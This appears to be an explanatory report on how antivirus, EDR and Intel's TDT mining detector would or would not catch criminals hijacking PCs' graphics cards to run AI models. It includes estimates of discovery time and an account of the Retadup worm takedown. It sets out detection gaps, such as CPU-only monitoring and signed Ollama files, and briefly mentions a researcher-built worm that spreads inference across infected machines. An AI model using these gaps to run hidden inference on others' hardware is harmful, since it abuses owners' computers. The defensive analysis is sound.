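Installed antivirus may be turned off or out of date. Worldwide figures on working protection are old. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) reported that about a quarter of computers had no up-to-date antivirus. Digital Journal reported that 73% of Windows computers had effective protection in 2017. That figure is uncertain because, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report (SIR) Volume 22 Highlights (Jan-Mar 2017)* (2017), the Microsoft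 report behind the news coverage listed why PCs were unprotected but not the overall share.

On Windows 8, which included Defender, only 5% of unprotected PCs had no antivirus. The most common problem was that someone had turned it off. On Windows 10, most unprotected PCs had antivirus that was paused. Owners can open the Windows Security app to see whether protection is on and when it last updated.

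### PCs that no longer get security fixes

Antivirus is less effective on an operating system whose maker has stopped fixing its flaws, because intruders have more ways to get in. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025. WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026) gives the latest worldwide estimates from Statcounter, a web analytics company:

| Windows version | Share of Windows PCs, October 2026 | Fixes for the operating system |
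|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 74.20% | Yes |
| Windows 10 | 25.22% | Only with extended updates, free for home users until October 12, 2027 |
| Windows 7, 8, 8.1 and XP | 0.57% | No |

Owners of Windows 10 PCs have to enroll to get the extended updates, and the Statcounter figures don't show how many have. The share of Windows PCs without current fixes could therefore range from about 0.6%, if everyone enrolled, to almost 26%, if nobody did.

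These are rough estimates, as WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) cautions. In Germany, Windows 11's share rose by more than 7 percentage points in September 2026 alone, which is a lot for one month of upgrades. The figures also combine home and work computers. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that 16.9% of PCs in company fleets had Windows 10 in July. Statcounter's figure for all PCs was about 30% in August, so Windows 10 may be more common at home than at work, although the two sources count PCs differently.

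People who play games are the most likely to own a powerful graphics card, and they don't seem to be far ahead of other users in upgrading to Windows 11. In June 2026, its share had just passed 70% in a survey of people who use the game store Steam (Hales, 2026, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*).

Microsoft plans to supply Defender on Windows 10 with new malware definitions, the data it uses to recognize threats, through October 2028, after the extended updates end. A Windows 10 PC could therefore have up-to-date antivirus but an operating system with known, unpatched flaws. Microsoft also warns that older systems may not get all of Defender's new features.

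### What EDR adds

Microsoft uses the Defender name for both antivirus and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. Defender Antivirus comes with Windows, while Defender for Endpoint is a paid EDR product for businesses.

When Defender Antivirus blocks a miner on a home PC, the owner gets a notification and can find the event later in the protection history. If the owner dismisses the notification, nobody else follows it up. In a company that uses Defender for Endpoint, the same event also raises an alert for security staff. They can look at what the program did before Defender blocked it, check whether other computers ran it, and cut an infected machine off from the network.

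EDR also records activity that seemed harmless at the time. If analysts learn in June that a program was malicious, they can search the records for computers that ran it in May. Antivirus mainly keeps a history of what it flagged. This difference matters for hijacked inference because downloading a large file, installing a well-known program and setting it to start with Windows may each look ordinary. An analyst with records of all three could connect them and ask the employee about them. The owner of a home PC would have to do that work, usually without the records.

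### How Intel's mining detector works

One feature of Defender recognizes mining from the work that the processor does. It uses Intel Threat Detection Technology (TDT), a set of functions that Intel offers to security companies. Microsoft described the process when it introduced the feature in 2021:

1. A part of the processor called the performance monitoring unit counts low-level events as programs run.
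2. Mining's repetitive calculations drive up some of these counts. When they pass a threshold, the unit triggers a signal.
3. A machine-learning model checks whether the pattern of activity matches mining.
4. If it does, TDT alerts Defender, which can block the program and notify the owner.

Criminals can disguise a miner's file or run the miner inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one). The processor still has to do the calculations, so the detector doesn't need to recognize the file.

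In 2022, Microsoft described a real attack in which malware set itself to start with Windows, contacted its operator's server, and placed mining code inside a running copy of Notepad. Processor use jumped and stayed at its maximum. TDT recognized this pattern, and Defender combined it with other suspicious activity, including the insertion of code into Notepad, before blocking the program.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for mining. Microsoft reported that Defender was finding miners on hundreds of thousands of devices a month in 2022, but that total covers all of its detection methods.

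### Which PCs have the detector

Published descriptions differ on who can use the feature, mostly because it has changed. In 2021, The Record's *Microsoft to leverage Intel CPUs to detect crypto-mining malware* correctly reported that only the paid Defender for Endpoint supported it, not the free antivirus in Windows 10. By August 2022, Microsoft was describing it as part of Defender Antivirus. The company's current documentation covers Defender Antivirus and Defender for Individuals, a product for home users, on Windows 10 and 11, and states that mining detection is on by default whenever Defender Antivirus is running.

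TDT's default setting is not entirely clear. According to *Intel TDT Integration Level*, a copy of Microsoft's text for the setting that controls TDT, Defender's regular updates determine the default, so Microsoft could change it without the owner doing anything. The text also says Microsoft will turn TDT on "if there is a known threat," which is consistent with the documentation because mining is a known threat.

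The sources also differ on which processors qualify. Microsoft gives the sixth generation of Intel Core processors as the minimum. According to a footnote to Intel's 2021 announcement, faster memory scanning, another TDT function, began with the sixth generation, but mining detection began with the tenth. A PC with a tenth-generation or newer Core processor should qualify by either account, while an older one may not. Intel's 2021 figure of nearly a billion TDT-capable PCs may therefore include many that can't use the mining detector.

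PCs with AMD processors don't have TDT, and many gaming PCs use AMD. Intel's Xeon processors, found in some workstations, don't support it either. An owner who replaces Defender with another antivirus product gets TDT's mining detection only if that product also uses TDT.

### Why it can miss a model on the graphics card

The performance monitoring unit counts events in the CPU. Microsoft states that the signal comes "exclusively from the utilization of the CPU." A model that runs on a separate graphics card uses little of the CPU, so the unit's counts might barely change. The original detector by Pott and colleagues failed to detect GPU mining for the same reason.

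TDT doesn't monitor activity on the integrated GPU or a separate graphics card. Descriptions of TDT mention a GPU because it can run its machine-learning model on the integrated GPU, a small graphics unit on the same chip as the main processor, so that detection doesn't slow the computer down.

If part of a hijacked model ran on the main processor, the counts would rise. The detector still might not flag it, because it checks for the pattern of mining, while inference is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

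Intel could probably train TDT to detect inference on the main processor, since TDT already detects ransomware. Intel says the ransomware detector recognized 93% of leading variants in a study it commissioned from the testing company SE Labs. Unlike ransomware, though, inference has legitimate uses, so a detector would also flag models that people run on purpose. Because hijacking is rare, many of the alerts would be false alarms, which is also a problem for GPU detectors.

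### Whether security products monitor the graphics card

A security product could collect the GPU figures for each program that Windows already provides to Task Manager.

Intel's overview of companies that use TDT describes how some security products use hardware data. CrowdStrike, which makes EDR software, uses TDT to scan memory up to seven times faster and to spot programs whose instructions run in a suspicious order. Microsoft uses it for memory scanning and to detect mining and ransomware, and ESET uses it against threats such as ransomware. Trend Micro's products use what Intel calls hardware-level telemetry. TDT's telemetry comes from the main processor, so it doesn't give these products readings of a separate graphics card's load.

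Some of them may still get GPU readings in another way. Microsoft's published alerts for the 2026 mining campaign are a better test because the miner used the GPU. Microsoft didn't describe any of these alerts as a response to GPU load, but they cover only one company's response to one campaign.

A company choosing a security product should ask whether it records GPU use for each program and whether it raises alerts based on that use. Records let an analyst check later whether an unfamiliar program was working at night. Alerts might reveal that program without anyone looking for it. A product could easily record GPU use without raising alerts, since an alert for every program that keeps a graphics card busy would go off whenever someone played a game.

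### Why antivirus may accept an inference program

Many software developers digitally sign their programs. The signature confirms who released the program and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show who installed the program on a particular computer or whether the owner agreed.

An unmodified copy of Ollama is the same file whether a hobbyist or an intruder installed it, so antivirus software that classified it as malware would block it for the hobbyist too. Security companies therefore have good reason to treat well-known inference programs as safe, with or without a digital signature.

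Criminals have combined legitimate programs with harmful instructions before. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes Retadup, a worm that spread across Latin America and installed cryptocurrency miners. It consisted of two files, a malicious script and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs scripts. Avast lists the interpreters Retadup used as not malicious in themselves.

The Retadup worm consisted of a legitimate script interpreter and a malicious script, which antivirus software could examine. Hijacked inference can instead use a legitimate inference program and a file of model weights that a hobbyist might download from the same website as the attacker. The harmful part may be the prompts, which can arrive over the network without being saved as a file. A scanner that checks both the program and the weights could correctly conclude that neither is malware.

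Changes to the rest of the computer can still reveal an intruder. In the Notepad attack, the malware had to change the startup settings and insert code into other programs to make a genuine Windows program mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who installs a model could set off some of the same alerts as the 2026 mining campaign, for example by adding a remote-access program, making the model start with Windows or setting the antivirus to ignore certain files.

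Ollama normally starts with Windows, so an automatic start is weak evidence by itself. Installation through a remote-access program that nobody in the household recognizes is stronger evidence, as is an antivirus exclusion for Ollama's folder, because a hobbyist has much less reason to do either. If an outsider misuses a model server that the owner set up, most of these steps never happen, so little triggers behavior-based alerts.

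Owners can also dismiss a correct warning. Retadup spread through shortcuts that looked like the victim's own folders, and Avast received hundreds of reports from people who thought its warnings about the shortcuts were mistaken. An owner who looks up a flagged inference program and finds a popular, legitimate product might be even more likely to dismiss the warning.

### How one detection protects other computers

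When antivirus software finds an unfamiliar program, it can send the file's hash, a description of its behavior or a copy of the file to the security company. Automated tests or analysts there decide whether the program is malicious. If it is, the company adds a detection signature, a pattern that identifies the malware. Other computers receive the signature with their next update, or can be protected within moments if they check with the company's servers when they encounter the file.

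Defender depends heavily on an internet connection. In March 2026, the testing organization AV-Comparatives tested it against 10,000 malware samples. Defender was among the best products when online, but offline it detected 89.2% of the samples, while several competitors detected 98.6% (*Is Microsoft Defender Enough?*, 2026).

The offline result matters less for hijacked inference, because a computer must be online to answer requests over the internet. But the test shows how much Defender relies on what Microsoft has learned from other computers, and Microsoft can learn less about a program that exists on only a few PCs.

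### How long the first report might take

The number of infected computers could affect how quickly a hijacking program is discovered. Suppose that N computers run the same program, and that each day there is a chance p on each computer that it leads to a useful report. For example, the owner might post the file on a security forum, or antivirus software might send it for analysis.

The chance that none of the computers produces a report on a given day is (1 − p)^N. When N × p is small, the chance of at least one report is therefore about N × p, which gives:

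average wait for the first report ≈ 1 ÷ (N × p) days

With p at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Infected computers | Average wait | Chance of a report within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 days | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 95% |

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured p for hijacked inference. If it were ten times higher, every wait would be a tenth as long.

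The ESEA case offers a rough comparison. If all 14,000 members' computers were mining and a user exposed the program after 16 days, p would be about 1 in 224,000. This is only one case, and a p several times higher or lower could easily have produced the same delay. The victims were also gamers who shared a forum, so p might be lower among other owners.

A network of computers hijacked to run models could be small. Retadup's victims had an average of about three processor cores, and one of its mining accounts earned only about $4,200 in almost a month, so its operators needed a great many machines to make money. Someone who wants to run models needs fewer computers with better graphics cards, and Microsoft drew a similar conclusion about the criminals behind the 2026 mining campaign. A network of a few hundred gaming PCs might go unreported for much longer than a mass infection.

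The formula assumes that reports from different computers are independent. It can handle differences between owners, because p can be an average, but not shared causes. For example, an antivirus update could flag the program everywhere on the same day, or the program could be quiet on every computer for the same reason.

Suppose p is the same for all 10,000 computers and is equally likely to be 1.9 in 100,000, if the program is easy to notice, or 0.1 in 100,000, if it isn't. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, but the expected wait is about 5 days in the first case and 100 in the second, for an average of about 53 days instead of 10. When nobody knows how noticeable a program is, the simple formula underestimates the expected wait.

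The formula also assumes that every infected computer runs identical code, so one report helps to protect them all. That may not hold when malware has several variants. The operators of the Retadup worm had 11 versions of their control server, each for a different variant. If 10,000 computers were split equally among ten variants, the first report would still take about ten days, but a signature for the reported variant alone might protect only 1,000 of them. Signatures based on features the variants share can protect more.

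An intruder who hijacks a GPU for inference could run an ordinary copy of Ollama, the same file that hobbyists install. A security company that received a report of the intrusion couldn't write a signature for that file without also flagging hobbyists' computers. It would have to target something specific to the intruder, such as the installer or the address of the control server.

### What it took to remove Retadup

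Reporting malware promptly and writing a good signature for it won't clean computers that have no antivirus software. Defenders can still reach those machines, and the removal of the Retadup malware in 2019 is a well-documented example.

The worm had spread to hundreds of thousands of PCs even though Trend Micro had published articles about it in 2017 and 2018 and Avast already had signatures for it. More than 85% of the victims had no third-party antivirus, and some who had it had turned it off. Most victims used Windows 7, which, unlike later versions, didn't come with full antivirus. Many looked for help on YouTube, where the five most popular removal videos had over 250,000 views in total. These videos usually covered only one variant.

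Avast began monitoring Retadup closely in March 2019, while investigating a miner that the worm had installed. Its analysts found a flaw in how infected computers communicated with the control server. The flaw let whoever ran the server send a reply that made the worm delete itself, without running any additional program on the victims' computers.

Most of the servers were in France, so at the end of March Avast contacted the French National Gendarmerie, which has a cybercrime unit. The Gendarmerie presented the plan to a prosecutor and obtained a copy of a server's disk from the hosting company. It gave Avast only the parts with no private information about victims. Avast tested the method on its own machines and watched for new variants. Both organizations had to work in secret, because if the operators had learned of the plan, they could have sent ransomware to every infected PC to make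 a last profit.

In July, the prosecutor approved the operation, and the Gendarmerie replaced the control server with one that sent the self-deletion reply. Several thousand computers connected in the first second. The FBI took down the parts of the network in the United States, and by July 8 Avast and its partners had cut off the operators. More than 850,000 computers connected between July 2 and August 19, according to TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*. The police had made no arrests.

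The operation took about three months to prepare, even though a flaw made the worm simple to remove and its server was in a country whose police were willing to act. The operation worked on computers with no antivirus because every copy of the worm regularly contacted the server for instructions.

A similar approach could work against hijacked inference if the infected PCs take their requests from a central server. Seizing that server would stop the requests, so the graphics cards would go idle, just as Retadup's victims stopped receiving mining jobs. Unless the program had a way to delete itself, the weights and inference software would stay on each disk until the owner removed them. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would be harder to stop this way, because its copies can send requests to other infected machines with GPUs.
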